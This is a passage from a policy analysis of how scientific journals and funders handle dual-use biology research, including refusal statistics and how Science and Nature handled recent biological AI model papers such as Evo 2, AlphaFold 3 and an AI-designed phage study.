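Osterholm and David Relman, another former member, had argued for reversing the burden of proof in Fouchier's case. Because the worst outcome was a catastrophic pandemic and the benefits were unclear, they wanted to err on the side of avoiding harm. Critics of the precautionary principle have pointed out that such a rule, applied to every paper, would stop much useful work. Rappert prefers to use precaution to organize the discussion. Reviewers would state their starting assumptions openly, involve people other than scientists and security officials, and consider whole lines of research instead of single papers. These ideas suit funding agencies better than journals, since an editor with one finished manuscript cannot decide what a field should study.

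Favouring publication may be reasonable, since most biology is beneficial and editors would otherwise have to argue over thousands of harmless papers. But it makes zero refusals weaker evidence that the papers were safe. If editors require proof of harm, they would refuse very few papers even if several were dangerous, because such proof is almost impossible to get before an attack.

### Papers that drop out of the count

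Some decisions about dangerous information never appear in journals' figures because authors make them before submitting a manuscript. In 2007 the National Academies and AAAS invited 10,000 life scientists to answer a survey on biosecurity, and 1,570 completed it. Rappert reports that nearly one in six of those who answered had changed their own research because they worried that it might help bioterrorists. They changed whether they did a project, whom they worked with, or how they communicated the results.

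Scientists who worry about misuse were probably more likely to reply, so one in six is too high for the profession as a whole. Even if none of the 8,430 people who did not finish the survey had ever changed anything, about 250 of the 10,000 had, which sets a floor of 2.5 percent. This is a share of scientists over their careers, not of manuscripts, so it is not directly comparable with Nature's 0.04 percent. It does suggest that informal caution among authors, as with the withheld botulinum sequence, is more common than formal action by journals.

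Other dual-use papers are left out of the count because an editor rejects them for ordinary reasons, and none of the journals in the NSABB's 2010 survey had a policy for such cases. The same can happen with grant applications. Between 2009 and early 2014, the Wellcome Trust, a large British funder of medical research, flagged two applications for possible misuse. It rejected both on scientific merit, so the number refused over security remained zero.

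The same may be true of Nature's 28 papers. The publisher rejected none of them because of their dual-use potential, but it may have rejected many for other reasons. The published figures do not include the fate of the 28. If, for illustration, the journal accepted 1 in 10 of them, about 25 would have been rejected anyway, and security concerns could have changed the outcome for only three. Three papers would be too few to judge how strict the editors were.

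This gap in the figures also lets an editor who feels uneasy about a paper quietly reject it as too specialized and avoid an argument over censorship. The counts cannot show whether this happens, but the 2011 survey result, that no editor had refused a paper on biosecurity grounds "alone", does not rule it out.

### The belief that refusal is futile

Finally, an editor may see no point in refusing a paper that will appear anyway. Imperiale and Casadevall observe that authors can post a preprint, try another reputable journal, or pay one of the predatory journals that will publish almost anything. Minari and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody scrutinized preprints for biosecurity. Campbell made a similar argument about countries in 2005, when he told the NSABB that strict rules in one country would be ineffective and might encourage scientists to move their research elsewhere. At the time,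 60 percent of submissions to ASM's journals included authors from outside the United States.

Preprints cannot explain the counts from 2003 to 2008, because biologists then had no large preprint server of their own. The option of submitting a rejected paper to another journal could explain them. Of the two papers that the editor at the 2008 meeting had rejected, one was published elsewhere, and Nightingale mentions no later publication of the other. Two cases are far too few to show how often rejection prevents publication, but the second suggests that it sometimes does.

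Journals have also helped make rejection futile. According to Campbell, *Nature* in 2005 normally protected authors' confidentiality rather than warn anyone about a paper it had rejected on security grounds, though editors could choose to alert the authorities. Journals had no system for warning one another.

Rappert questions the assumption that knowledge cannot be controlled once someone has produced it. Repeating an experiment takes practical skill that a paper cannot fully convey, so the spread of a dangerous capability can be slowed and sometimes reversed. But the less of that skill a paper conveys, the less harm a journal prevents by refusing it.

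Refusing a paper is futile if it is bound to appear somewhere else. This explains why editors refuse so few papers better than it explains why they flag so few, since they can still record a concern. But it probably also makes them less likely to flag papers. Asking an adviser for a security opinion takes time and may offend the authors, and an editor who expects to publish the paper whatever the adviser says has little reason to ask.

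## Whether the review criteria fit biological AI models

Journals designed their security reviews for papers about experiments on microbes and toxins. Biological AI models are trained on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, to make biological predictions or designs. A paper presenting one may describe no work with a pathogen, and the part most open to misuse may be a file on another website. Most of the checks that ASM and the other publishers use would probably let such a paper through, because some concern organisms and experiments that the paper does not contain, and others take place after the authors have released the model.

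### What an AI model paper releases

Besides its text, the paper may come with:

- code, the programs that train and run the model;
- model weights, the learned numbers that make the trained model work, which let anyone who has them run and retrain it;
- training data, such as a collection of protein sequences;
- designed sequences, which the model has produced and the team may have tested in a laboratory.

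An editor reads the text and any sequences the authors print or attach. The code, weights and data are usually on other sites, and the manuscript only links to them. Testing the model would take computing equipment and specialist skill, and ASM and Springer Nature do not ask editors to do it in their published procedures.

Authors also decide when to release these files. At an April 2025 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison explained that in traditional publishing, a model typically comes out with the final paper. Many developers now prefer a more open system, in which they can post weights, code and data at any time and on almost any platform. Some skip journals and preprint servers and announce the model on their own website.

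Few sites that host these files check them for security. Curators at Dryad, a repository for research data, check every submission for sensitive material and can refer authors to a repository with controlled access. Jennifer Gibson of Dryad told the workshop that no other general repository reviews what it publishes. Developers seldom add safeguards either. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 1,100 biological AI models that found safeguards against misuse in fewer than 1.5 percent of them.

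### The stages of review, in order

Suppose a university team has trained a model on a large public collection of protein sequences, some of them from viruses. The model predicts which changes to a protein will leave it working. The team demonstrates the model on industrial enzymes and antibodies, posts a preprint with a link to the weights, and submits the paper to a journal that reviews manuscripts the way ASM does.

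Screeners at the preprint server have the first chance to notice a problem. Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press told the workshop that bioRxiv and its medical counterpart, medRxiv, screen submissions for dangerous material and escalate the doubtful ones. He said the servers needed more resources and a way to know what to worry about. In this case, the screeners would see a paper about enzymes and antibodies.

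The journal's software then searches for the names of listed agents, which the paper's text probably doesn't contain. If the authors attach a table of every species in their training data, the software may match dozens of names, because large public collections include sequences from many dangerous organisms. Staff would learn little about the model from either result.

ASM's checklist works no better, because an honest editor would answer no to all eight questions. The answers could be no even if the team had built the model specifically to predict how viruses escape immunity, as long as it had tested the predictions only against published data.

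Author declarations are more promising, at least at Nature Portfolio, which asks authors on a form whether misuse of their work could threaten public health, a question broad enough to cover a model. But a team that thinks of its model as a tool for improving enzymes will probably tick "no", and it will have no approval number from a regulator to report.

For peer review, a journal would probably choose specialists in machine learning and protein science, who could judge whether the model works as described. To judge what else it could do, they would need test results that the paper may not include. Most safety tests are for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and many consist of written questions. A model that handles only protein sequences cannot answer them, so it has to be tested with computational tasks instead. When Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues wrote *Dual-use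 capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025), no outside group had published a security assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures.

Even with good test scores, nobody knows whether a designed protein or virus works until someone makes it. Making a dangerous one to find out could cause an accident. Developers can test harmless stand-ins, but a reviewer then has to judge how far the results apply to dangerous designs.

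Without firm evidence, reviewers fall back on their own attitudes to risk. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a company that makes DNA to order, described a long security review of a paper he had worked on with Microsoft. The reviewers' opinions varied widely, and the most cautious tended to have the most influence because the authors removed information until everyone was satisfied. EvolutionaryScale, which develops protein models, asked its outside experts to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks, and they reached agreement fairly easily. An editor could give reviewers the same instruction, but they might then overlook what people could do with the model later.

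If a reviewer flags the paper, the senior editors have to decide whether it is DURC. The definition covers only research whose results someone could directly misapply. A person who wanted to misuse this model would first have to get a useful design from it, then build the design and make it work in a laboratory, so the editors could reasonably conclude that the paper falls outside the definition.

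But much of the risk depends on what happens after publication. Hanke and colleagues point out that other people can retrain an open model on viral data and improve its performance on tasks relevant to misuse. Users also find abilities that the developers did not foresee. One participant at the National Academies workshop gave the example of protein structure prediction, which researchers later adapted to design new proteins. Others at the workshop worried that many harmless-looking tools could add up to a dangerous one. Rappert raised the same concern about reviewing laboratory papers one at a time, but software is much easier to combine than experiments.

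A committee of microbiologists would struggle with these questions, which are difficult even for better-equipped institutions. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which works on biodefence, has begun extending its DURC reviews to computational research. Jim Brase of the laboratory said "we definitely do not have the tools that we need" to make consistent decisions about releasing data and models.

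### What a journal could still change

If the committee concludes that the model is risky but the weights are public, cutting a paragraph from the paper has almost no effect, because anyone can still run the model. Refusing the paper would deny the authors a publication and perhaps reduce the number of people who hear about the model, but neither refusal nor delay would remove any copies.

The journal has more power if the authors have kept the weights private, because it could make managed access to the model a condition of publication. One form is a closed platform where researchers run the model without downloading it and custodians check the results before releasing them. Few academic teams can afford such a platform. Brase also doubted that developers could release a design system in stages, since a user either has access or does not.

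Data exclusion, which means leaving hazardous data out of a model's training set, has to happen before training, so an editor who asked for it would be asking the team to retrain the model. It can also make a model less useful for some research. EvolutionaryScale left millions of viral sequences out of the open version of its ESM3 model, and Nick Sofroniew of the company said this weakened the model for some tasks that virologists and vaccine researchers care about. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, also left out some viral data. Retraining with the missing data can restore some of the lost ability.

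For these reasons, several people with journal experience want the main decision made earlier. Michael Imperiale told the National Academies workshop that publication was "way too late in the process" to stop dangerous work. He added that ASM had still never rejected a manuscript on security grounds. Valda Vinson of *Science*, who co-chaired the workshop, called journals the last step and wanted risk assessment to come before submission. Sever agreed about starting earlier, but also thought journals can and should act as gatekeepers.

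Many journals that publish AI research have no dual-use policy. Hurst and Bobier (2025) examined the policies of leading journals, which they chose using Google Scholar's metrics and the Scimago journal ranking. About half of the life-science journals had a relevant policy, compared with 22 percent of the AI journals. The life-science figure is far higher than the one in *One Study, Two Paths*, but that survey sampled journals at random, so the difference may not mean that policies have spread. The gap between the two fields matters more here because researchers who build a biological AI model can publish in either kind of journal.

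### The US policy of July 2026

The policy that the United States Government (2026) adopted in July for "stopping high-risk life sciences research" fits laboratory work better than earlier policies did, but it does little for papers on AI models. It drops the list of organisms and covers any microbe, infectious material or toxin that can cause harm. Federal agencies may not fund research on such an agent if the work aims at, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes and is capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that disrupts the health system. If those results are only possible, an independent body has to review the proposal first. The seven outcomes closely resemble the categories in the earlier policies.

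The hypothetical AI project would normally fall outside the policy, because the outcomes it covers must involve a biological agent. Research done entirely on computers is not prohibited, even if it develops models or uses them to design new agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government considers a concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify an agent designed in such work. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes this as a line between high-risk research and solely technological studies.

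The 2024 policy recommended that institutions voluntarily review computer models that could directly enable the design of a new agent or a more dangerous pandemic pathogen. The 2026 policy that replaced it does not include this recommendation, though the White House science office will convene a group to monitor developments in AI and biology.

The policy suggests that journals consider setting up procedures for potentially dangerous research and reviewing such manuscripts more strictly. Authors must describe their precautions, any conditions of their funding and the status of their institution's review in the cover letter, but only if the journal asks them to. Editors who handle virology papers therefore have a good reason to start asking, but for most AI model papers, authors would have no institutional review to report.

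Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance, and experts disagree about what the policy will mean in practice. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who favours stricter controls, said the policy could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University thought its purpose was to discourage infectious disease research in general.

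### Capabilities as a trigger

Pannu and colleagues propose judging a biological AI model by what it enables people to do, regardless of which organisms it covers. They took 13 outcomes of concern from the 2024 policy and matched each with things an AI model might do. Most of the outcomes, such as greater virulence or a wider range of hosts, are also on ASM's checklist, but Pannu and colleagues are concerned with models that help someone design or predict these changes. Their list adds models that help someone make a toxin more potent, create a new toxin or make a pathogen harder to detect.

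Pannu and colleagues would prioritize models that could help someone enhance a pathogen able to cause a pandemic, or recreate an eradicated one. They also include methods for producing large amounts of data on dangerous traits, since others could train models on the data. The only example they considered fully realized and validated in 2025 was the use of AI to generate versions of viruses that evade immunity.

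A journal could adopt this trigger by rewording its checklist. ASM's question about virulence, for example, would cover models that could help someone make a pathogen more virulent as well as experiments that do so. This would catch models built for a sensitive purpose, such as EVEscape, which predicts the mutations that let a virus escape immunity. A flag would not mean the journal should refuse such a paper, because vaccine developers need the same predictions.

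The trigger is harder to apply to general models like the one in the hypothetical paper. Its authors did not set out to study viruses, but the model might handle viral proteins well. An editor could ask them to test this and report the result in a model card, a short standard document on a model's data, uses and abilities. But there is no agreed threshold for what score is too high. Pannu and colleagues want governments and developers to set thresholds in advance and decide what should happen when a model crosses one. Until they do, the list can help an editor choose which papers to send to an adviser, but it cannot settle whether to publish them.

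### Restricting a narrow band of data

In *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science*, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) focus on the data used to train AI models. They propose that governments, funders and other organisations restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data that poses particular risks when combined with AI. Almost all other biological data would stay open, and governments would regularly reassess the restrictions. Imperiale is a co-author.

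Researchers have developed the idea into five Biosecurity Data Levels, numbered 0 to 4, with stricter access rules at each level. Hanke and colleagues would require a review before training if a model will use data from levels 1 to 4, or if its developers can reasonably expect it to have a capability of concern. Reviewers would weigh risks against benefits and recommend precautions while the team could still adopt them easily. Hanke and colleagues consider this fairer to developers than imposing heavy demands at publication.

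Data are also a convenient trigger for editors, because authors know what they trained their model on and normally describe it in the paper. A question about data levels therefore needs less judgement than one about future capabilities. The levels still need more precise definitions, and restricting data does not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

The proposal would also conflict with many journals' rules if a laboratory produced data in a restricted category, because those journals require authors to put new sequences in a public database before publication. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* made an exception for the botulinum sequence in 2013 without settling who could see it. Journals could write an exception into their policies now and name a controlled repository for restricted data.

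An earlier review would give editors something to check. Under the scheme that Hanke and colleagues propose, a team might commit to managed access if tests show that its model can predict successful variants of viruses outside its training data. An editor could ask for the commitment and the test results, and check whether the team had done what it promised. The weak point, as in laboratory research, is that the scientist leading the project would have to flag it, and might lose time or funding by doing so.

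### RAND's disclosure framework

*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) describes how a biosecurity centre at the research organisation RAND decides whether to release its own findings. Researchers submit their proposal with a 10-question form that typically takes less than half an hour to fill in. If the project goes ahead, they complete a second, 16-question form within eight weeks, or by the midpoint of a shorter project. They fill in both forms again at the end, before publication.

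Some of the answers are scores from 1 to 5 for how likely harm is and how serious it would be. The averages place the project in one of four groups, each with a recommended response:

| Risk group | Recommended response |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed without restrictions |
| Intermediate | Publish without hazardous details, such as methods or sensitive datasets |
| High | Do the research, but share results only with people who need them |
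| Critical | Do not do the research |

For example, a project that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences falls into the intermediate group. The centre's leaders make the final decision and can ask a panel of internal and outside experts for advice.

Atanda and colleagues warn that chances of 0.01 percent and 1 percent can receive the same score, although the expected harm differs a hundredfold. Many worries about AI models concern very unlikely but very severe outcomes, and for these the framework's guidance is to use careful judgement instead of relying on the grid. The framework also focuses on hazardous information and treats technologies and products as secondary, so it suits a paper's text better than its model weights.

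Editors could make more use of the four responses. If a journal agreed on them in advance, it would not have to invent a solution for each difficult paper the way the editors of the botulinum and H5N1 papers did. It could also ask authors for their final form, if they had completed one, to learn what had worried them during the project. Atanda and colleagues encourage institutions to consider publishing anonymous case summaries and totals of their reviews, which no major journal publisher does regularly.

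### The case for control at DNA synthesis and in the laboratory

Some specialists would put the main barrier after the computer work. A model produces only information, and anyone who wants to cause harm with a design must turn it into a physical organism or toxin. This usually means ordering DNA, and Diggans called DNA synthesis the bridge between digital design and biological material. Companies screen orders by checking who the customer is and comparing the sequence with known hazards, and more than 40 companies belong to a consortium that works on common screening rules.

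If that barrier holds, journals gain little by restricting models. Screening also works against people who use a model that no journal has reviewed, and it leaves scientists free to share their work. Editors would have far less to do, since they would not need to predict how strangers might retrain a model.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 gives this view some support. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) summarizes a National Academies report, which found that biological models had limited ability to predict how pathogens cause disease. According to *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), the same report recommends against blanket restrictions based on hypothetical risks. Researchers have shown that AI-designed proteins could get past some screening software, but developers were able to patch it. The designs the researchers tested in a laboratory were not active enough to work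 as intended.

An older case also suggests that reading papers is the easy part of making a biological weapon. Atanda and colleagues warn about open publication by recounting how al-Qaeda's deputy leader started an anthrax programme in 2001 after studying Western biomedical publications. The case does show that terrorists read journals, but the group set up only a basic laboratory and never achieved the large-scale release it had planned.

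However, this barrier is not secure enough to rely on alone. Screening guidance is voluntary, so a customer may find a company that does not follow it. Screening also depends on a sequence's resemblance to known ones, and AI design tools can reduce that resemblance. The laboratory stage is getting easier too, as AI agents and automated laboratories take over more of the work. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* found that "plenty of hurdles remain" for anyone trying to make a bioweapon with AI, but quoted an expert who expected the risk to be much higher within a year unless someone intervened.

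Since screening DNA orders stops some misuse and journals usually see a model too late to contain it, heavy security reviews of every AI model paper would be a poor use of editors' time. A short question about capabilities and training data would take little effort, and it would be most useful when authors have not yet released the weights. Journals also remain important for papers whose misuse requires no DNA. The anthrax and milk-supply papers that worried editors in the 2000s modelled attacks that involved no DNA order for a company to screen.

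## How Science and Nature handled recent biological AI papers

*Science* and *Nature* have published four prominent papers on biological AI since 2024. From what the authors and editors have described, neither journal rejected or cut any of them on security grounds. The authors made most of the security decisions, usually before submission. In 2025 *Science* agreed to managed access for the most sensitive parts of one paper, as its authors had proposed.

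### A test of DNA-order screening

A team led by Microsoft found that AI design tools could rewrite hazardous proteins so that DNA companies' order-screening software often failed to recognize them. *Science* published the paper on 2 October 2025, two years after the discovery.

The team spent most of that time deciding what to disclose. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann noticed the weakness in autumn 2023, while preparing a case study for a workshop. They followed the practice of computer security researchers, who keep a flaw secret until there is a fix. On a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann said that the main screening tools had a first patch within a week or two and that the team wrote its paper within a month. Deciding what the paper should contain and how to release it took another year and a half or more.

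The team told the DNA companies' consortium about the flaw and the patches in about July 2024, and posted a preprint that December. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reported that the patched tools caught an average of 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. Because the tools still missed the other 3 percent, the team had a reason to withhold some details even after the fix.

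Government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts had given the authors contradictory advice. Some wanted everything published so that other scientists could reproduce the work and build better screening, while others thought the details would help an attacker. These consultations appear to be the long review that James Diggans, one of the authors, described to the National Academies workshop. The manuscript submitted to *Science* left out the sensitive details and explained why.

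The peer reviewers then asked for some of those details. Horvitz told reporters there was "an obvious tension in the air among peer reviewers" about how to proceed, according to Live Science's *AI can now be used to design brand-new viruses*. To check how well software detects dangerous designs, a scientist needs to see which ones it caught and which it missed, but a list of the misses is also what someone trying to get past the software would most want.

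The reviewers could not settle this by checking how dangerous the designs were. The team had not made any of the proteins to see whether they worked, as Arturo Casadevall pointed out in Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025). He thought such a test would be an important reality check, but that the treaties against biological weapons might prohibit it.

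### Managed access through IBBIS

In response to the reviewers' request, the authors proposed managed access. They worked out the details with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit that now decides who may see the withheld material. *Science* accepted the arrangement.

The authors assessed whether publishing each part of their data would let someone do more than they already could with open-source tools. This let them publish a good deal that they had left out of the preprint. They divided the rest into three tiers. The first contains the redesigned protein sequences, the second adds the results showing which ones the software flagged, and the third contains the code.

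A researcher who wants any of this applies to IBBIS with proof of identity, an intended use, and a link to a recognizable institution or a good explanation for not having one. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Tessa Alexanian, IBBIS's technical lead and another of the paper's authors, said the process borrows from the checks DNA companies make on their customers. The rules mainly set out what would disqualify someone, because IBBIS expects to approve most requests. It gives rejected applicants a list of reasons, and they can reply.

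Successful applicants sign an agreement that bars them from disclosing what they receive. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* adds that the system provides for releasing the material once the risk has subsided, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. An endowment from Microsoft pays for storing the data and running the programme indefinitely.

Few academic groups could offer the same. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) describes an unnamed organisation whose project closely resembles this one. The organisation expected to use staff time to check every applicant and to pay lawyers to draft the agreements and handle export controls. It also lacked guidance on how strict the access rules should be for each level of risk.

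The arrangement provides an authority able and willing to manage access, which the H5N1 papers lacked in 2012. It also leaves the decisions to a third party, as Paul Keim suggested after the botulinum case.

However, IBBIS is not fully independent, because one of its staff is an author and Microsoft funds the programme. A scientist who suspected the patches worked less well than the paper claims would have to ask an author's organisation for the data to prove it. The expert committee and the written reasons for refusal make an unfair decision less likely, but an appeal to someone outside IBBIS, perhaps an editor at *Science*, would be a better safeguard.

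Microsoft believes this is the first time a leading journal has formally endorsed tiered access for handling hazardous information. The botulinum case is consistent with that claim, because the journal set up no system for sharing the sequence. Authors have also withheld results on their own initiative. Michigan Public reports that a few years earlier, a team used AI to design possible nerve agents and did not publish the structures.

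Most scientific journals require authors to make data and tools openly available, and the editors' main contribution was to allow an exception. Several people told Carter and Butchello that they had negotiated with publishers over which parts they could restrict. Horvitz credited Michael Funk, Holden Thorp and Valda Vinson at *Science*. The authors chose to withhold the material, and the reviewers pressed them to release more of it, so this was not an intervention and would not be counted as one in tallies like those from ASM and Nature Publishing Group.

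It is unclear how much the restriction achieves. The design tools are open source, so a skilled person without access could still rebuild much of what IBBIS holds, though it would take more work. Diggans, who runs biosecurity at Twist Bioscience, suggested that few people would want it, since his company had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years. But that figure includes only orders the company noticed, and the paper is about orders that screening would miss.

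Alexanian called the programme an experiment and said IBBIS was already discussing similar arrangements with other researchers. Its first test took a year and a half, far too long to be a model for ordinary papers. A second team could reuse the tiers, application process and agreements, and the authors hope it will need much less time.

### Evo 2: a year of review after release

*Science* could negotiate over the screening paper because the authors had kept the sensitive files private. *Nature* had no such opportunity with Evo 2 because its developers had already released the model with a preprint in February 2025. Evo 2 can predict the effects of mutations and write new stretches of DNA. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, built it with the chip company Nvidia, Stanford and other universities.

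*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete release: the model weights, the code for training and running the model, and the training data, about 9 trillion letters of DNA. *Nature* published the paper online on 4 March 2026. By then, according to Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, people had downloaded the model more than 88,000 times from one site and more than 100,000 times from another, and the training data more than 48,000 times. Other papers had cited the preprint over 200 times.

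The main safeguard came before the release, when the developers trained Evo 2 without viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The training data did include phages, which infect only bacteria, although Brian Hie of Stanford, one of the project's leaders, said in Stanford Report's *Generative AI tool marks a milestone in biology* that the team had left out "the genomes of viruses". When the team tested whether the exclusion had worked, Evo 2 performed poorly on human viruses, and attempts to make it produce proteins from dangerous ones gave "effectively random" results.

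The Evo 2 team also included specialists. Pannu led the work on capabilities of concern, and Tina Hernandez-Boussard, a Stanford professor of medicine, advised on safety tests with viral sequences. So people with relevant expertise considered the model's risks more than a year before it appeared in a journal, when the team could still change the training data.

Retraining can undo some of the data exclusion, and the Arc Institute says future models will need further safety work as they become more capable. A developer who gives access through a website can monitor for suspicious use and keep safeguards in place. Carter and Butchello note that users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, and that some version of a fully open model will probably remain available permanently.

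Hie's team spent about a year in peer review, and the additions that Stanford Report and the Arc Institute describe are scientific. The researchers put DNA designed by Evo 2 into mouse cells, where it controlled which stretches of DNA were open or closed. They arranged these stretches to spell short words in Morse code. Neither account mentions a change that *Nature* requested for security reasons. Such a request might appear in the reviewers' reports and the authors' replies, which *Nature* publishes alongside many of its papers.

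In that year, a reviewer with security concerns could still have persuaded *Nature* to ask for more tests of what the model can do with human viruses, or for a fuller account of how the team chose which data to exclude. Other developers might have learned from the answers. Rejecting the paper would not have affected anyone who already had the model.

Early release also had advantages. Hie said the team wanted to share Evo 2 quickly because it might help with research on human disease, and feedback from users helped the developers refine it during the review. Independent researchers could test its abilities and safeguards, which two or three peer reviewers would struggle to do. If such testing reveals a problem, however, the developers cannot withdraw a model that is already open.

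### Phages designed by AI

One team that used Evo 2 included several of its developers. Samuel King, a graduate student at Stanford, tested with Hie and others whether Evo 2 and its predecessor could design the complete genome of a virus. They chose phages, starting from a well-studied one that infects the gut bacterium *E. coli*. They posted a preprint on bioRxiv in September 2025, and *Science* published the paper on 6 August 2026.

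The team picked 302 designs for testing, according to watson's *KI-generierte Viren funktionieren im Labor*. Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026) reports that the researchers built 285 of them, and that 16, about 1 in 18, produced phages that could reproduce and kill bacteria. Some of the 16 outcompeted the natural phage, and a mixture of them killed *E. coli* strains that had become resistant to the natural phage. Doctors might one day use designed phages to treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

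These phages cannot infect people, but the concern is that someone could apply the approach to viruses that do. King told Live Science that the method was difficult and slow, and that anyone who wanted to make a deadly virus would find older techniques easier. Oliver Crook, a protein chemist at Oxford who was not involved, told The New York Times (2026) that the new phages were very similar to natural ones. Diggans added that a whole genome gives DNA companies much more to check than a single protein does, so designs like these should be fairly easy to screen.

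Those points are reassuring about the method as it stood in 2025, but less useful for predicting the next version. Allison Berke of RAND told Scientific American (*Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?*) that nobody knows how quickly early signs of ability in viral design would turn into full ability. It is also unclear whether a model needs data on a particular virus to recreate it, or could work it out from related ones. If it could, data exclusion would have to cover far more than the dangerous viruses themselves.

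The researchers had taken their precautions before any journal was involved. They worked only with phages, used a harmless strain of *E. coli* and chose models that had not been trained on viruses that infect animals or plants. They also checked that the models could not produce such viruses unaided. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University, who was not involved in the research, called the decision to exclude those viruses from the training data commendable because scientists in this position "don't get any guidance from anywhere".

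The authors shared some of this experience in the paper. Zhang Mengran (2026), in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that they advise teams designing whole genomes to consult safety specialists throughout a project, and that they think existing safety frameworks could cover such work if adapted somewhat.

*Science* published the paper with a commentary by Hanke and his colleague Thomas Inglesby. The commentary came from outside critics of the rules, unlike the editorials that journals often print beside worrying papers. CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards* quotes their central complaint, that the ability to compose viral genomes with AI now exists but "the governance to safely steer it does not".

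They argued that nobody should use AI in this way to generate genomes of pathogens that infect eukaryotes, because this might create a new pathogen that existing countermeasures could not contain. They also wanted governments to legally require the screening of DNA orders instead of relying on companies to volunteer. A journal cannot impose either measure, but *Science* brought the proposals to the attention of people who can by printing them beside the result. That was probably as much as it could do by then, because the preprint had been public for 11 months and Evo 2 for about 18, and other researchers had already adapted the model for different tasks.

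The commentary appeared about a week after the US government announced its new policy on high-risk research, which mostly excludes work done only on computers. Toby Webster of Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on biotechnology safeguards, told Scientific American that the field was "running on a lot of goodwill". Hernandez-Boussard had said in 2025 that funders and publishers should help make safety evaluations a requirement. No account of the phage paper suggests that *Science* asked for one, though the researchers had already done much of what one would involve.

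### AlphaFold 3: a restriction for mainly commercial reasons

Two years earlier, *Nature* had been in a much stronger position with AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the shapes of proteins and how they fit together with other molecules. When the journal published the paper in May 2024, DeepMind had released neither the code nor the weights, and scientists could use the model only through a website that DeepMind controlled.

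Many researchers were angry that *Nature* had not enforced its own rules on sharing code. More than 1,050 people eventually endorsed an open letter to the journal making this complaint, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* (2024). According to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*, researchers also complained that even the peer reviewers had not received the code, despite repeated requests.

Magdalena Skipper, *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, replied in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) that the journal considers many factors in deciding whether authors must share data and code, "including the potential implications for biosecurity". In such cases, she said, editors work with authors on alternatives such as pseudocode, which sets out a program's steps in a form that people can read but computers cannot run.

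Her statement described how *Nature* makes these decisions in general, so it is weak evidence that security determined this one. According to ASBMB's opinion article *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, DeepMind never explicitly gave biosecurity as its reason for limiting access, although the company had consulted about 50 outside experts on the model. DeepMind did give a commercial reason. It said at first that the website struck the right balance between helping researchers and protecting its commercial interests, according to a *Nature* news story that appears in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. Isomorphic Labs, a DeepMind spin-off, was using AlphaFold 3 to develop drugs.

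DeepMind also changed its mind quickly, which suggests that security was not the main reason. After more than 500 people had signed the letter, it promised to release the model for academic use within six months. In November 2024 it let anyone download the code for non-commercial use and gave the weights to academic scientists who asked for them. No new safeguard or security assessment appears in the accounts of that decision.

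The result still resembles managed access. Carter and Butchello report that by January 2026 anyone could use a version of AlphaFold 3 through DeepMind's servers, but only people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation could download the weights. A company that wants to keep competitors out has to check who its users are, and that check may also deter some people who intend harm. But the check was not designed to find them, and a dangerous person can have a university affiliation.

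The reviewers' lack of access matters for security as well as reproducibility, because a reviewer who cannot run a model has to rely on the developers' description of what it can do. *Nature* could have insisted that reviewers test AlphaFold 3 in confidence, with the code and weights still closed to everyone else. That would have protected DeepMind's commercial interests and given the editors an independent opinion on the risks.

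### Release against publication

The table lists the main dates and the options the journals still had at each one. Neither journal has described what it considered, so these are the options open to an editor in principle.

| Date | What happened | What the journal could still change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | *Nature* published AlphaFold 3, with access only through a website | Until that day, almost everything, including the terms for sharing code and weights |
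| November 2024 | DeepMind released the code, and the weights to academics on request | Nothing about access, which was DeepMind's decision |
| December 2024 | The Microsoft-led team posted its screening preprint without the sensitive details | Access to all the withheld data and code |
| February 2025 | The Evo 2 team posted its preprint with the weights, code and training data | The text of the final paper and any extra tests, but not access to the model |
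| September 2025 | The phage team posted its preprint, using models that were already open | The final text, extra tests and anything the authors had not yet posted |
| October 2025 | *Science* published the screening paper with managed access | Until that day, the terms of access; since then IBBIS has applied them |
| March 2026 | *Nature* published Evo 2, about 13 months after its release | The text of the paper |
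| August 2026 | *Science* published the phage paper, 11 months after the preprint | The text of the paper and the choice of commentary |

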